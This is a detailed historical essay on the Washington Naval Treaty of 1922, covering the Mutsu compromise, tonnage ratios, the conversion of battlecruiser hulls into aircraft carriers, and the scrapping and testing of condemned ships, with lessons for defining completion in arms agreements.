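Hughes, Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō dealt with the *Mutsu* in private meetings that began on 12 December, with Maurice Hankey, a British official, taking notes. Because tonnage did not reflect how much better a new ship was than an old one, they used the 1916 battle of Jutland between the British and German fleets as a dividing line. Naval designers had learned a good deal about armour from the British ships that blew up there, and a "post-Jutland" ship was one whose design took account of those lessons. Hughes said that if Japan kept two such ships, the United States and Britain would both have to build.

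On 13 December he proposed that the United States should finish the *Colorado* and the *Washington*. Balfour replied that Britain had nothing comparable. Designers had drawn up the *Hood* before Jutland and altered her afterwards as far as they could, but Balfour had been told she was far from the ship they would have designed after the battle. He wanted to build two of the four huge ships Britain had ordered in 1921, and offered to scrap additional older ships in exchange. Katō had no instructions about this but said he would personally take the risk of agreeing.

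Hughes refused, because ships of that size would have upset the balance between the American and British fleets. He wanted each ship limited to 35,000 tons. The next day Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships if Britain could have the larger ships, and Hughes asked him to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well. They argued into the evening before Balfour agreed to give up four older ships in return for two new ones of 35,000 tons each, which became the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Hughes read out the settlement to a naval subcommittee on 15 December.

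Japan gave up the *Settsu*, an older battleship that the original plan would have spared. The United States agreed to scrap the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware* once its two new ships were ready. Britain was to scrap the *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* and *Thunderer*. The *Thunderer* took the place of the *Erin* in the December bargain.

The result in modern ships was as follows. It counts the *Hood* as post-Jutland, although the Americans conceded only that she was partly so.

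| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's plan | *Maryland* | *Hood* | *Nagato* |
| With the *Mutsu* and no compensation | *Maryland* | *Hood* | *Nagato*, *Mutsu* |
| The treaty | *Maryland*, *Colorado*, *West Virginia* | *Hood*, *Nelson*, *Rodney* | *Nagato*, *Mutsu* |

The middle row shows why Hughes and Balfour would not let Japan keep the Mutsu as a favour. Japan would have had twice as many modern capital ships as either the United States or Britain. But in the bottom row, the three modern American ships came to 97,800 tons and Japan's two came to 67,600, a ratio of 10 to 6.9. Japan therefore got almost exactly the ratio in the ships that mattered most in 1922 that it had failed to get for the whole fleet.

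The choice of the second American ship shows how unreliable a percentage of completion can be. Hughes had named the *Washington*. According to Navy General Board, he later suggested finishing whichever ship had had the most money spent on it, and the *West Virginia* replaced her. Yet the *West Virginia* was 60% complete, both by cost and by a congressional committee's estimate, against nearly 76% for the *Washington*. If these figures are right, the navy had spent more on the less complete ship. The *Washington* was listed for scrapping, and the treaty's replacement table, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, gives her age as zero.

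### What happened to the totals

Article II of the treaty made these exchanges exceptions to the list of ships each power could keep. The United States would add two ships of 32,600 tons each and lose two of 20,000 tons each, a gain of 25,200 tons. Britain would add 70,000 tons and lose 91,500. Japan had already made its exchange, so its total did not change.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Ratio |
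|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships on the treaty's lists | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 10 to 11.6 to 6.0 |
| After the Article II exchanges | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 10 to 10.6 to 5.7 |
| Limits on replacement tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 10 to 10 to 6 |

Japan saved the *Mutsu* but ended up with less tonnage relative to the United States than Hughes had first offered. The ratio would return to 10 to 6 only after the navies had replaced their old ships in the 1930s. Katō Tomosaburō presumably thought a new battleship was worth a slightly lower ratio, and he was surely right, since much of the tonnage in these totals was old.

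An American naval officer also complained about the ratio. *Professional Notes*, Rockwell and Heffernan's digest of naval news, reprinted his October 1922 article, which pointed out that Britain would lead the United States by about 33,000 tons, practically one capital ship, until the replacement programme was complete, so the 5 to 5 ratio discussed in the newspapers did not yet exist.

### What the exception cost

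Compared with Hughes's plan, the settlement let five more modern battleships into service, about 169,000 tons in all. The *Mutsu* needed little or no further spending, and the *West Virginia* needed about $10 million. The two British ships were the most expensive. Lord Lee, a former head of the Admiralty, estimated that they would cost £6.5 million each, or about £16 million for the pair once all their stores and reserves were included. At least £10 million of this would go on wages, and according to Rockwell and Heffernan's digest, the British labour movement, normally hostile to armaments, was eager for the work to begin.

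This also weakened Hughes's original proposal that all building should stop at once, which was easy to understand and check. After December, the rule exempted two American ships, as well as two British ships that nobody had yet begun and that would be among the most powerful battleships in the world. The delegates had to adjust the holiday from building battleships to fit these exceptions, as a second report headed *The Naval Ratio*, of 14 December, pointed out.

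Admiral Beatty was happier. He had feared that Britain's fleet would fall behind in quality and that its shipyards would lose the ability to build large ships. His government was ready to overrule him, and he had hurried back to London to argue the case. The exception that let Japan keep the *Mutsu* gave the British navy an opportunity to address these different concerns, and Maurer concludes that the ship helped Beatty more than his lobbying did.

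Britain also got credit for cancelling its four large ships of 1921, which it had barely started. Navy General Board describes a consensus among historians that the government formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining counters, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for the ships. This may be too strong. Rockwell and Heffernan's digest mentions £810,000 in the naval estimates for the ships' guns, some of which the navy had ordered and later used for the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Maurer, too, believes that Britain had reluctantly decided to compete. Whatever Britain intended, the American plan added next to nothing to its existing strength for these ships, because so little work had been done on them, but counted their full 172,000 tons as a British sacrifice. A government that can order equipment cheaply and cancel it for full credit has a strong incentive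 to do so before a negotiation.

### Could Hughes have refused?

Japan might have accepted the treaty without the *Mutsu*. Navy General Board calls her retention non-negotiable, and every fallback in Katō's instructions from his government included her. But the newspaper report of 14 December described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as unconditional, accompanied by "an earnest plea" from Katō about the strength of feeling at home. Katō also believed Japan could not afford to continue the arms race, and he had already overruled his experts on a matter they cared about more than the ship.

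Katō had given up the 70% ratio, and his position in the navy depended on winning something in return. Before news of the *Mutsu* bargain was out, two Japanese newspapers had attacked the agreement on the ratio as a surrender to the United States, according to *European Navies* (New Zealand Herald, 1921). He would have found it much harder to defend the treaty if the Americans had also made Japan scrap a battleship that its navy had just commissioned. Tokyo might then have refused to ratify the treaty, or Katō's opponents might have taken over naval policy sooner than they did, though Japan would probably not have walked out of the conference over one ship.

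Hughes had little reason to find out. President Harding told a journalist that if the other powers would not agree and wanted a race, the United States would go all out in building warships. Maurer argues that the administration had designed its offer partly to win over voters and Congress for more warships in case the other powers rejected it. According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1922), the United States would have 20 capital ships of fighting value with the treaty and 41 without it, Japan would have 10 and 23, and Britain 22 and 23. The treaty therefore meant 35 fewer ships across the three navies, compared with the five that the concession on the *Mutsu* let in.

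Bruce Berkowitz, a writer on arms control whom Maurer criticises, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because no parliament would have paid for all those ships anyway. He may be right about the full programmes, but the *Colorado*, *Washington* and *West Virginia* might have been ready within eighteen months, and Maurer points out that each month of work made the remaining ships harder to scrap. Negotiators in 1923 would have had several more ships like the *Mutsu* to argue about. The exception had serious drawbacks, but a long delay would have been worse, and failure much worse.

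### Define completion before naming ships

Hughes would have avoided some of the dispute if he had begun with a test, such as whether a navy had commissioned a ship by a certain date, and sorted the ships by it. Instead, his plan named the *Mutsu* first and left the delegates to argue afterwards about whether it had classified her correctly. She would have passed the test with a cutoff of 11 November 1921 but failed it with a cutoff of 1 October. In either case, Hughes would have known the result in advance and could have balanced the rest of the plan around it. If she had failed, Japan would still have fought to keep her, but it could no longer have said that the Americans had got their facts wrong.

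A navy decides for itself when to commission a ship, so if commissioning is enough to count a ship as complete, a government that expects a limit will hold the ceremony early and finish the work afterwards. Requiring that no work remain would exclude nearly every ship, since dockyards are always correcting something. A firmer test would combine a formal act with one or two events that outsiders can check, such as a completed set of gunnery trials, and would judge ships as of a date before anyone knew about the planned limit. The same difficulty would arise with an accelerator that its owner has installed but not yet switched on.

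A clause that counts part-built items also has to state what the percentage measures. Two ships can rank differently by money spent, labour done or weight built into the hull, as the *Washington* and *West Virginia* apparently did. The clause should also state who makes the estimate and who may challenge it, and it should separate how much an unfinished item adds to its owner's starting strength from whether the owner may finish it. Hughes gave the American hulls partial credit toward starting strength but still condemned them. This was consistent, but he never explained it very clearly, which makes the Japanese suspicion of a trick easier to understand.

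The treaty avoided having to define completion by naming the *Mutsu* in its list of ships that Japan could keep. Once three governments had agreed on that, it no longer mattered whether she had been 98% or 100% complete in November. A chip agreement could not list every chip by name, so it would have to rely entirely on its definition of completion.

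## Turning unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers

The 1922 treaty let a navy keep a condemned capital ship in its fighting fleet only by finishing or rebuilding it as an aircraft carrier. A carrier needs high speed, a long deck for takeoffs and landings, and space for hangars, and a battlecruiser's hull was already long and fast. The United States and Japan each converted two hulls begun as battleships or battlecruisers. All four ships fought in the Pacific war, and three of them sank in the first half of 1942.

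### Five articles on carriers

The delegates settled the carrier totals in Article VII on 30 December 1921, according to Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, a cable report from Washington. The Italian delegate complained that his country's proposed share would allow only one ship, and said it needed two so that one would always be in service. France wanted three, including one for its colonies, where it thought aircraft would be useful for police work. Japan also asked for three. Hughes remarked that the requests reflected the capital-ship ratio, and the meeting agreed on the final totals. At the normal limit of 27,000 tons per carrier, these allowed exactly five full-sized ships for each of the larger navies and three for Japan.

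Article IX set that limit and then made an exception to it. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a navy could build up to two carriers of as much as 33,000 tons each, provided it stayed within its total carrier tonnage allowance. "In order to effect economy", it could convert them from finished or unfinished ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap under Article II. The larger size was also allowed for new ships, so economy was a reason only for using existing hulls.

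The exception allowed every party two ships, whatever its ratio. Japan was allowed 60% of America's carrier tonnage but could have just as many of the largest carriers. Two ships of 33,000 tons each would have left it only 15,000 of its 81,000 tons for other carriers.

Articles IX and X also limited carriers' guns. Naval Gazing explains that the delegates wanted to stop a navy from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling her a carrier. No carrier could have a gun larger than 8 inches. If she had any guns larger than 6 inches, she could carry at most ten guns, or eight if she displaced more than 27,000 tons. Neither limit counted anti-aircraft guns or guns of up to 5 inches. The treaty did not limit the number of aircraft.

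Lord Lee, a British delegate, told the December meeting that carriers were still at the experimental stage. Article VIII therefore classed existing carriers as "experimental", which let navies replace them without the usual twenty-year wait. This was sensible for a ship like the *Langley*, a slow converted coal carrier that gave the US Navy its first flight deck. But the November 1921 cutoff excluded the battlecruiser conversions, which were not yet carriers at that date and were at least as experimental. A navy that converted two hulls and disliked the results could not replace them until the 1940s.

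Finally, Article XIII forbade a navy to turn any other condemned ship back into a warship.

### Why the Americans wanted an exception

The request to keep two of the ships came from Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, he had also helped to prepare the plan to stop all building at once, which would have meant giving up both ships.

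The navy had wanted very large carriers since before the conference. Shipscribe, a website that catalogues the navy's design drawings, lists a study for a new 35,000-ton carrier dated 17 November 1920. Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier 1922* describes a May 1921 design for a 39,000-ton, 34-knot ship, which the navy hoped to include in its next building programme. These tonnages probably include some fuel, so the ships would have been lighter by the treaty's measure, but still well above 27,000 tons. The navy was also considering converting its battlecruisers, an idea that History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers* first dates to early 1921.

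The navy lacked money from Congress. A press report in Utah Digital Newspapers, from when the navy still had battleships on order, describes two rival House bills for a pair of carriers. One would have allowed up to $30 million for each carrier and blocked spending on two battleships until Congress had paid for the carriers. The other would have taken $52 million from destroyers, submarines and a transport. Neither bill produced a carrier. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the army air service told the committee that American aviators knew little about how to use carriers, because Britain was keeping its data secret.

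After the treaty, the navy had six battlecruiser hulls that it could not finish as battlecruisers. It could not have cut one of them down to 27,000 tons, so conversion depended on the higher limit. On 21 February 1922, two weeks after the signing, Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation, urged a House committee to build the full carrier allowance. According to Patriots Point's *USS Lexington, CV-2, Commissioned 1927*, he said that without it the United States would have a second-best navy, worth about as much as "a second-best poker hand". Congress didn't go that far, but on 1 July it authorised two conversions, more than a year before the treaty took effect.

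### Counting the cost of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The navy chose the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* because they were the furthest along of the six, at about one-third complete. It estimated that converting a hull would cost $22.4 million, compared with $27.1 million for building a similar carrier from scratch. It had already spent $6.7 million on each hull.

The $6.7 million already spent on the hull should be counted in the cost of both options or of neither, because the navy could not recover it even by scrapping the hull. Adding it only to the cost of conversion brings that figure to $29.1 million and makes the new ship look $2 million cheaper.

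| Millions of dollars per ship | Convert the hull | Scrap the hull and build a new carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent on the battlecruiser | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Still to spend | 22.4 | 27.1 |
| Total | 29.1 | 33.8 |

Either way, conversion was $4.7 million cheaper, a saving of 17% on the money still to be spent. The true saving also depends on what the navy could have earned by selling the hull for scrap and what it would have owed the builders for cancelling the work. The next section covers both.

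A converted battlecruiser would be cheaper than a carrier designed as one, but slightly worse. She would be half a knot slower and have 16% less hangar space, and her narrow stern would give pilots a smaller target when landing. She would, though, have better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects of Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) criticized navies for choosing their carriers "for considerations other than their fitness for that use", and gave the two battlecruiser hulls as examples.

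The estimates turned out to be much too low, as the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels* (1927) describes. When Congress authorised the conversions, it kept the existing limit of $23 million a ship, which had to cover the money already spent as well as the new work. By the navy's figures, this was about $6 million too little from the start, unless the estimates included items that the limit left out. Congress had expected wages and prices to fall towards their pre-war level, but they rose. In 1925 Congress raised the limit to $34 million, and two years later the navy needed it raised to $40 million to avoid stopping work that spring. Each ship eventually cost about $45 million.

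Excluding the $6.7 million, each conversion cost $38.3 million, which was 71% more than estimated and $11.2 million more than the estimate for a new ship. If a new ship would have stayed on budget, the overrun wiped out the promised saving several times over.

A new carrier probably wouldn't have avoided the cost increases. It would have needed the same workers and materials at the same prices, and the same untried equipment for handling aircraft. According to the committee, the later increases came mainly from shipyards having so little work. For long periods the two carriers were the only important jobs in yards equipped for far more, so most of the overheads were charged to them. The treaty had helped cause this shortage of work, which would have raised the cost of a new carrier too.

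Some of the trouble was specific to conversion, though. The hulls were sitting on their builders' slipways, so the navy could not invite other yards to bid, as it could have for a new design. The builders refused a fixed price, partly because the amount of work was hard to estimate. The navy had to pay their costs plus a fee of $2 million a ship, which gave them little reason to economise.

A new carrier would have cost as much as a conversion if it had run 41% over its estimate. With the same 71% overrun as the conversions, it would have cost $8 million more than a conversion. Conversion may well have saved money, but this is less certain than it seemed from the original figures. Any comparison of conversion with replacement should allow for the lack of competition and for unexpected problems inside a half-built object, and should ignore what the owner has already spent.

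### How 36,000 tons fitted under a limit of 33,000

The converted ships were also too heavy. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* describes a preliminary plan of February 1922 for a ship of 38,830 tons in normal condition, which the designers put at exactly 33,000 tons by the treaty's definition. The navy later came to expect almost 36,000 tons by that definition, roughly what the finished ships displaced. The navy could have saved the weight by halving the engine power, but that would have made the ships about 7 knots slower, and speed was one of the hulls' best features.

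The treaty generally forbade the parties to reconstruct the ships they kept, but it allowed them to add protection against aircraft and submarines. A navy could "equip existing tonnage with bulge or blister or anti-air attack deck protection", adding up to 3,000 tons to each ship. (A bulge is an extra compartment along the side of the hull that absorbs the explosion of a torpedo.) The Americans argued that they could use this allowance while still building the carriers, which raised the limit for each carrier to 36,000 tons.

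The treaty's wording counts against builders who claim the 3,000-ton allowance for an unfinished carrier. The rule covers the reconstruction of "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", and its obvious purpose was to let navies modernise ships in mid-life. An unfinished carrier does not yet have a completed tonnage to which a navy could add 3,000 tons. If builders can count the allowance from the start, every limit on a new carrier is effectively 3,000 tons higher than the treaty stated.

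The best reply is that the navy could have finished a 33,000-ton ship, sent her back to the yard a week later, and legally added the bulges and deck armour. Under the American reading, it could build the same ship without the wasted work. The ships had the kind of protection the rule describes, and their hulls already existed, although they were not yet carriers. But this defends the reading only if the final 3,000 tons consisted of such protection, and the navy looked for a rule because its whole design was too heavy.

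In the end, no other power challenged the reading. The extra weight also did not count towards the American total. In 1927 the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs still listed the ships at 33,000 tons each, which left 69,000 tons of the American allowance for other carriers. At their real weight, they would have left 63,000. The 6,000-ton difference was less than 5% of the total allowance, which may help to explain why no one objected.

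American officers were less relaxed about other navies' tonnage. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the British disclosed that their capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons, more than the treaty's list showed, because the list had used an older British measure. Braisted calls this a shock to the Americans, who had thought they were close to parity. The older measure was legal for ships already in service in 1922, but that allowance did not cover the new American carriers.

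The drafters could easily have prevented the dispute about the 3,000 tons by stating either that the allowance began some years after a ship's completion or that no ship could exceed its class limit on the day it entered service.

### Japan loses a hull and picks another

Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers *Amagi* and *Akagi*. It had spent about ¥8 million of the *Akagi*'s ¥24.7 million budget, and the Diet then voted another ¥90 million to turn the two ships into carriers. If the two budgets covered the same things, the ¥45 million per ship was nearly three times the cost of finishing the *Akagi* as a battlecruiser. Conversion saved money only compared with building a new carrier.

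On 1 September 1923, fifteen days after the treaty took effect, an earthquake struck the Tokyo region and damaged the *Amagi* so badly that she was not worth repairing. Japan decided instead to convert the *Kaga*, a battleship it was supposed to scrap. On 7 November its ambassador, Hanihara, told Hughes about the change. The Otago Daily Times' *Washington Treaty* (1923) called it a "minor variation", and its version of the cable rounded the *Kaga*'s declared size of 26,900 tons down to 26,000.

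The treaty contained no procedure for exchanging one hull for another, but Japan didn't need one because Article IX let each power use "any two" of its condemned ships without naming them. This general rule worked better here than a list of names would have. If the delegates had named the *Amagi* and *Akagi* in the text, as they did the *Mutsu* in the list of battleships, Japan might have needed the consent of four other governments and perhaps their parliaments.

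Japan was also fortunate that the *Kaga* still existed. The treaty gave Japan six months to disable her and eighteen to finish scrapping her, and Japan had been slow to dismantle ships while it waited for France to ratify. If it had scrapped its condemned ships as promptly as Britain did, it might have had no suitable hull left. Negotiators who allow substitutions in an agreement have to consider how long the possible substitutes will exist.

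A British Admiralty minister told Parliament in early 1924 that, because of the exchange, losing the *Amagi* meant "little or no material loss" to Japan, according to Hansard. The exchange did preserve the number of carriers, but the *Kaga* was an inferior replacement. She could make 27.5 knots as a carrier, compared with 32.5 for the *Akagi*, and her flight deck was 64 feet shorter. Japanese designers also experimented with a different exhaust system on her, and its hot gases interfered with landings and made some crew quarters almost uninhabitable.

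### Were the Japanese carriers really 26,900 tons?

Japan gave the standard displacement of both ships as 26,900 tons, 100 tons below the normal limit. Together they used 53,800 of Japan's 81,000 tons, leaving 27,200, enough for a third full-sized carrier. Because neither ship exceeded 27,000 tons, the treaty also allowed each to carry ten heavy guns, while the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* could carry only eight each. Japan gave each ship ten 20-centimetre (7.9-inch) guns.

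The figure of 26,900 tons is hard to believe. The *Akagi* displaced about 34,400 tons at full load and could hold 3,900 tons of oil and 2,100 of coal. Without that fuel, she would have displaced about 28,400 tons. The treaty's measure also excluded reserve feed water, and perhaps aircraft fuel, of which she carried about 400 tons. These exclusions would have had to total around 1,500 tons to bring her down to 26,900, which is possible but seems like a lot.

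The same calculation for the *Kaga* gives only 24,000 tons, well below even the declared figure, so her published "full load" must describe a ship with partly empty fuel tanks. If the same is true of the *Akagi*, her real standard displacement was higher than 28,400 tons.

The ships' later history supports this conclusion. Japan rebuilt both in the 1930s, after which the *Kaga* had a standard displacement of 38,200 tons and the *Akagi* 36,500. The *Akagi* needed far less work than the *Kaga*, yet measured from the declared 26,900 tons she gained almost as much weight, 9,600 tons against 11,300, probably because both ships had been heavier than declared to begin with. This evidence doesn't establish their exact displacement in the 1920s, but both were probably over the 27,000-ton limit and so carried two more heavy guns than the treaty allowed.

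The *Kaga*'s rebuilding clearly breached the treaty under any reading. Japan finished it in June 1935, eighteen months before the treaty expired. The work added 11,300 tons to the ship, when the rules allowed 3,000. Even the generous American reading allowed a carrier no more than 36,000 tons, and the *Kaga* exceeded that by 2,200.

The other powers had little chance of catching this at the time. In 1924 the British prime minister confirmed that the powers had to report details of new ships only for capital ships and carriers (Hansard, 1924). Even for those, no navy could weigh another's ships to check the figures. An observer counting the *Akagi*'s guns from the shore would have found ten, the correct number for a ship of her declared size.

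### Conversions in Britain and France

Britain had no half-built capital ships to convert, so it used two finished ships. The *Courageous* and *Glorious* were large, fast cruisers with 15-inch guns, and neither appeared on the treaty's list of capital ships that Britain could keep. Work on the conversions began in 1924 and ended by 1930. Each ship was 18,600 tons, well below the 33,000-ton limit.

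By August 1921, before the conference began, France had decided to scrap four of its five unfinished prewar battleships and complete the fifth, the *Béarn*, as a carrier, Rockwell and Heffernan's digest of naval news reported. Finishing all five as battleships would have cost about £28 million and produced five inferior ships. France thus chose almost the same outcome as the treaty on its own, because the ships were out of date. Article II did not condemn any French ships, so the *Béarn* did not depend on the permission to reuse condemned hulls.

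The effect of conversion on the three largest navies shows in the figures that the Senate committee gave in March 1927.

| Carrier tonnage, March 1927 | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 12,700 (*Langley*) | 67,290 (*Argus*, *Eagle*, *Hermes*, *Furious*) | 36,400 (*Hōshō*, *Akagi*) |
| Under conversion | 66,000 (*Lexington*, *Saratoga*) | 37,200 (*Courageous*, *Glorious*) | 26,900 (*Kaga*) |
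| Total | 78,700 | 104,490 | 63,300 |
| Treaty limit | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

Britain led in total tonnage because it had started earlier, but much of this was in small or slow ships. In the United States and Japan, the two large conversions made up about 85% of all carrier tonnage. On declared figures, Japan's pair had 82% of the tonnage of the American pair, although the ratio that Katō Tomosaburō had accepted for carriers as a whole was 60%. (The *Hōshō*, at 9,500 tons, was too small to be a carrier under the treaty, which defined one as a ship of more than 10,000 tons.)

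### What the big carriers did

The American ships entered service in 1927 and the Japanese ships joined their fleet in 1927 and 1929. Until then, neither navy had a carrier that was both large and fast. The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs explained that the *Langley* was too slow and too small for the navy to develop proper tactics with her. Battleships and cruisers could carry two or three aircraft each, but they had to land on the water and wait for the ship to hoist them aboard, which was impractical in a battle.

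The navy learned most of its carrier tactics by trying out the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* in large annual exercises. By the mid-1930s many experts thought that the two ships were too big and that smaller carriers could do the job equally well. The navy's next carrier, the *Ranger*, had less than half the tonnage of either ship. With more experience, the navy decided that large carriers were worth having.

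Japan at first expected its carriers to support the battleships in one decisive battle. From about 1932 its navy gave equal importance to destroying enemy carriers, which meant striking first with as many aircraft as possible. It then learned to operate its carriers as a single force. The *Akagi* led that force against Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the *Kaga* sailed with her. Both attacked Rabaul and Darwin in the following weeks. The *Lexington* sank in May 1942 in the Battle of the Coral Sea, the first battle between carriers. A month later, American dive bombers wrecked the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at Midway. The *Saratoga* survived the war, and the US Navy used her as a target in the atomic bomb tests of 1946.

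The conversion clause therefore gave the United States and Japan, the two most likely enemies in the Pacific, two ships each with which their navies learned carrier warfare. It also did what the negotiators wanted, since none of the four ships could have fought as a battleship. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* lost their 16-inch guns and the heavy armoured structures beneath them. The clause probably made the treaty easier to accept, because each navy could save two of its condemned ships and some builders kept a large contract, but no delegate is on record as saying the treaty depended on it.

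The treaty's carrier rules were weak because they restricted guns rather than aircraft. The delegates feared that a carrier might be a battleship in disguise, but a carrier's main weapon is its aircraft, as the Senate committee pointed out. The *Lexington*'s design allowed for 78 of them.

### Could the delegates have known?

Some people in 1922 expected much from carriers. Moffett thought a navy without enough of them would be second-rate, and Mitchell loudly insisted that aircraft could sink battleships. The delegates took carriers seriously enough to limit both their size and their total tonnage, which they did not do for submarines.

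But few people expected carriers to replace battleships, and the design of the ships is good evidence of this. The navy's construction bureau doubted that aircraft could do the work of guns, so it gave the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* eight 8-inch guns each, although firing them across the flight deck would probably have damaged it. The Japanese did much the same. As late as 1927, the Senate committee wrote that the value of aircraft in a fleet action could not be "definitely determined" until the two ships were in service. If the navy's supporters in Congress did not know by then, Hughes could hardly have known in 1921. But he could have known that he was letting each navy spend a lot of money on a technology that nobody yet understood, which was a reason for caution.

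Whether a stricter treaty would have prevented the outcome is much less clear. Britain had several carriers before the conference, and Japan had decided to follow the *Hōshō* with two larger, faster ships. The US Navy had been designing large carriers since 1920. If the delegates had banned conversion, each country could still have built new carriers of 27,000 tons, and two of 33,000 tons unless those were also banned. Four of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor were built as carriers from the start.

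The clause probably made more difference to timing, especially in the United States. Congress had not paid for a new carrier before the treaty, and after the two conversions the navy did not complete another until 1934. If it had scrapped the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, it might have spent the late 1920s with only the *Langley* while its officers were working out what carriers were for. Japan, which had less money but seems to have been more determined, would perhaps have been a few years behind as well.

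The battleship limits, like the clause, encouraged navies to build carriers. Navies had no room for new capital ships but a great deal of room for carriers, so ambitious admirals had good reason to take an interest in aircraft. During the Cold War, the political scientist Hedley Bull warned nuclear negotiators about this effect, since limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. The historian John Kuehn takes a more positive view. In a U.S. Naval Institute interview, *Agents of Innovation* (2009), he rejects as a myth the idea that the treaty was uniformly bad for naval innovation.

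According to a later essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, limits on ships, bases and budgets made American admirals rethink how to cross the Pacific and redesign their carriers and submarines accordingly. The essay contrasts them with Japanese leaders, who fought for better ratios, concentrated on a decisive battle, and spent heavily on the giant *Yamato* battleships. Each navy had received two carriers under the same clause, so the clause alone cannot explain how the navies used them.

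By American estimates from 1922, a ban on conversion would have cost the United States about $9 million in total if it had built two new carriers instead. That is small compared with the $330 million it had already spent on its unfinished capital ships. A ban might have delayed large carriers by a few years, but the delay would have come in the 1920s, when the Pacific was at peace. By 1941 both navies would very likely have had large carriers anyway, though with less experience using them.

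## Scrapping the other unfinished ships and settling the contracts

After the conversions, the United States still had eleven unfinished capital ships to dispose of. Japan had the battleship *Tosa*, the wrecked *Amagi* and whatever material its yards had gathered for two more battlecruisers. Britain had cancelled its four ships before laying a keel, so it only had contracts to settle.

### Disable first, destroy later

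The treaty required a navy to get rid of a ship in two steps. It first had to make her "incapable of further warlike service". According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, this meant taking the following things ashore or destroying them on board:

- all guns, the essential parts of guns, fire-control tops and the revolving parts of turrets
- the machinery that worked the gun mountings
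- fire-control instruments and range-finders
- ammunition, explosives and mines
- torpedoes, warheads and torpedo tubes
- radio equipment
- either the conning tower (an armoured command post) and all side armour, or all the main engines
- platforms and other equipment for aircraft

The navy had until 17 February 1924, six months after the treaty took effect, to do this. It then had until 17 February 1925 to finish scrapping the ship by sinking her permanently, breaking her up or converting her into a target. Breaking up meant destroying or removing all machinery, boilers and armour, and all deck, side and bottom plating. A navy could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time.

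The treaty does not explain why it set two deadlines, but the reason is fairly clear. Breaking up a battleship was slow, so with only the final deadline, a navy could have kept its condemned ships armed for well over a year while it waited to see what its rivals did. The early deadline took the ships out of every fleet at roughly the same time. A government that changed its mind in the seventh month would have gained little, because although a crew could quickly put back range-finders and ammunition, refitting side armour or engines was a major dockyard job.

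Ships that a navy could keep until their replacements were ready, such as the American *Delaware*, had separate deadlines. The navy had to start disabling the old ship by the day it completed the replacement. If the replacement was late, the navy had to start within four years of laying its keel, so it could not keep the old ship indefinitely by building slowly.

Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations, but not the ban on turning a condemned ship back into a warship. This exception mattered mainly for ships that still existed in some form, such as those used as targets, because nobody could rebuild a ship that had been cut up.

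### A list written for ships that had guns

The list of parts was poorly suited to unfinished ships, because most of it concerned guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio and aircraft, which a hull on the slipway did not have. The battleship *Massachusetts* was 11% complete, so she must have met nearly all of the list's requirements before scrapping began. The phrase "further warlike service" also implies earlier service, which an unfinished ship had not seen.

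The six-month deadline therefore gave rivals almost no protection against an unfinished hull on a slipway, because its builders could have resumed work as easily after the deadline as before. Only the final step, destroying the hull, gave real protection. The list did affect hulls already launched, since these had armour or engines to remove.

A better first step for an unfinished ship would have been to cut out a part that is slow to replace, such as a section of the keel. Leaving this out did no harm in 1923, because the United States sold its unfinished hulls to shipbreakers within about three months. But a drafter who copies the two steps for other half-built equipment should check that the first step removes something the equipment already has.

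### The *Washington* and the *Tosa*

The *Washington*, nearly 76% complete, was the furthest along of the condemned American ships. Cressman (2016), in *Washington (BB-47)*, dates her launch to 1 September 1921, five months before work stopped. The navy used her to test how well a modern battleship could withstand modern weapons.

TIME's *Army Navy Versunken* describes the tests. The navy set off 2,000-pound bombs in the water around her to imitate near misses from aircraft, and set off explosives against her side to imitate torpedoes. Aircraft dropped inert armour-piercing bombs on her deck, and the battleship *Texas* fired 14-inch shells at her. She sank off Virginia on 25 November 1924, twelve weeks before the deadline.

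The navy kept the detailed results secret. Admiral Edward Eberle, its most senior officer, said this was natural because no other nation was scrapping such a modern ship, so none had the benefit of such an experiment. The results went to the General Board, a group of senior officers who were preparing a report on whether aircraft had made battleships obsolete.

Eberle was wrong about other nations, because Japan had carried out similar tests on the *Tosa* five months earlier. The *Tosa* was newer and larger than the *Washington*. Japan had launched her in December 1921, while the conference was meeting, and according to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, the navy had planned to finish her in March 1923. When work stopped, her hull was essentially complete and she had the fixed armoured bases for her turrets, but no turrets or guns.

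In June 1924 the Japanese navy set off five charges, each containing 100 to 350 kilograms of explosive, against her hull below the waterline. Each let in about 700 to 1,200 tons of water. A shell from a 16-inch gun did much more damage, letting in about 3,000 tons. It fell 25 metres short, continued underwater, pierced the hull more than three metres below the waterline and exploded in an engine room.

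Japanese designers learned from the ship the treaty had condemned that a near miss could be more dangerous than they had expected. When they designed the *Yamato* battleships in the following decade, to be built after the treaty expired, they therefore extended the side armour well below the waterline.

This was legal because the rules did not forbid a navy to test weapons on a condemned ship while disposing of her. They required the navy to disable the ship and then sink her, break her up or convert her into a target by the deadline. A ban on tests would have been hard to enforce, since a navy could learn a good deal from almost any method of sinking a ship. The drafters could have required navies to share the results, though all of them would have disliked that.

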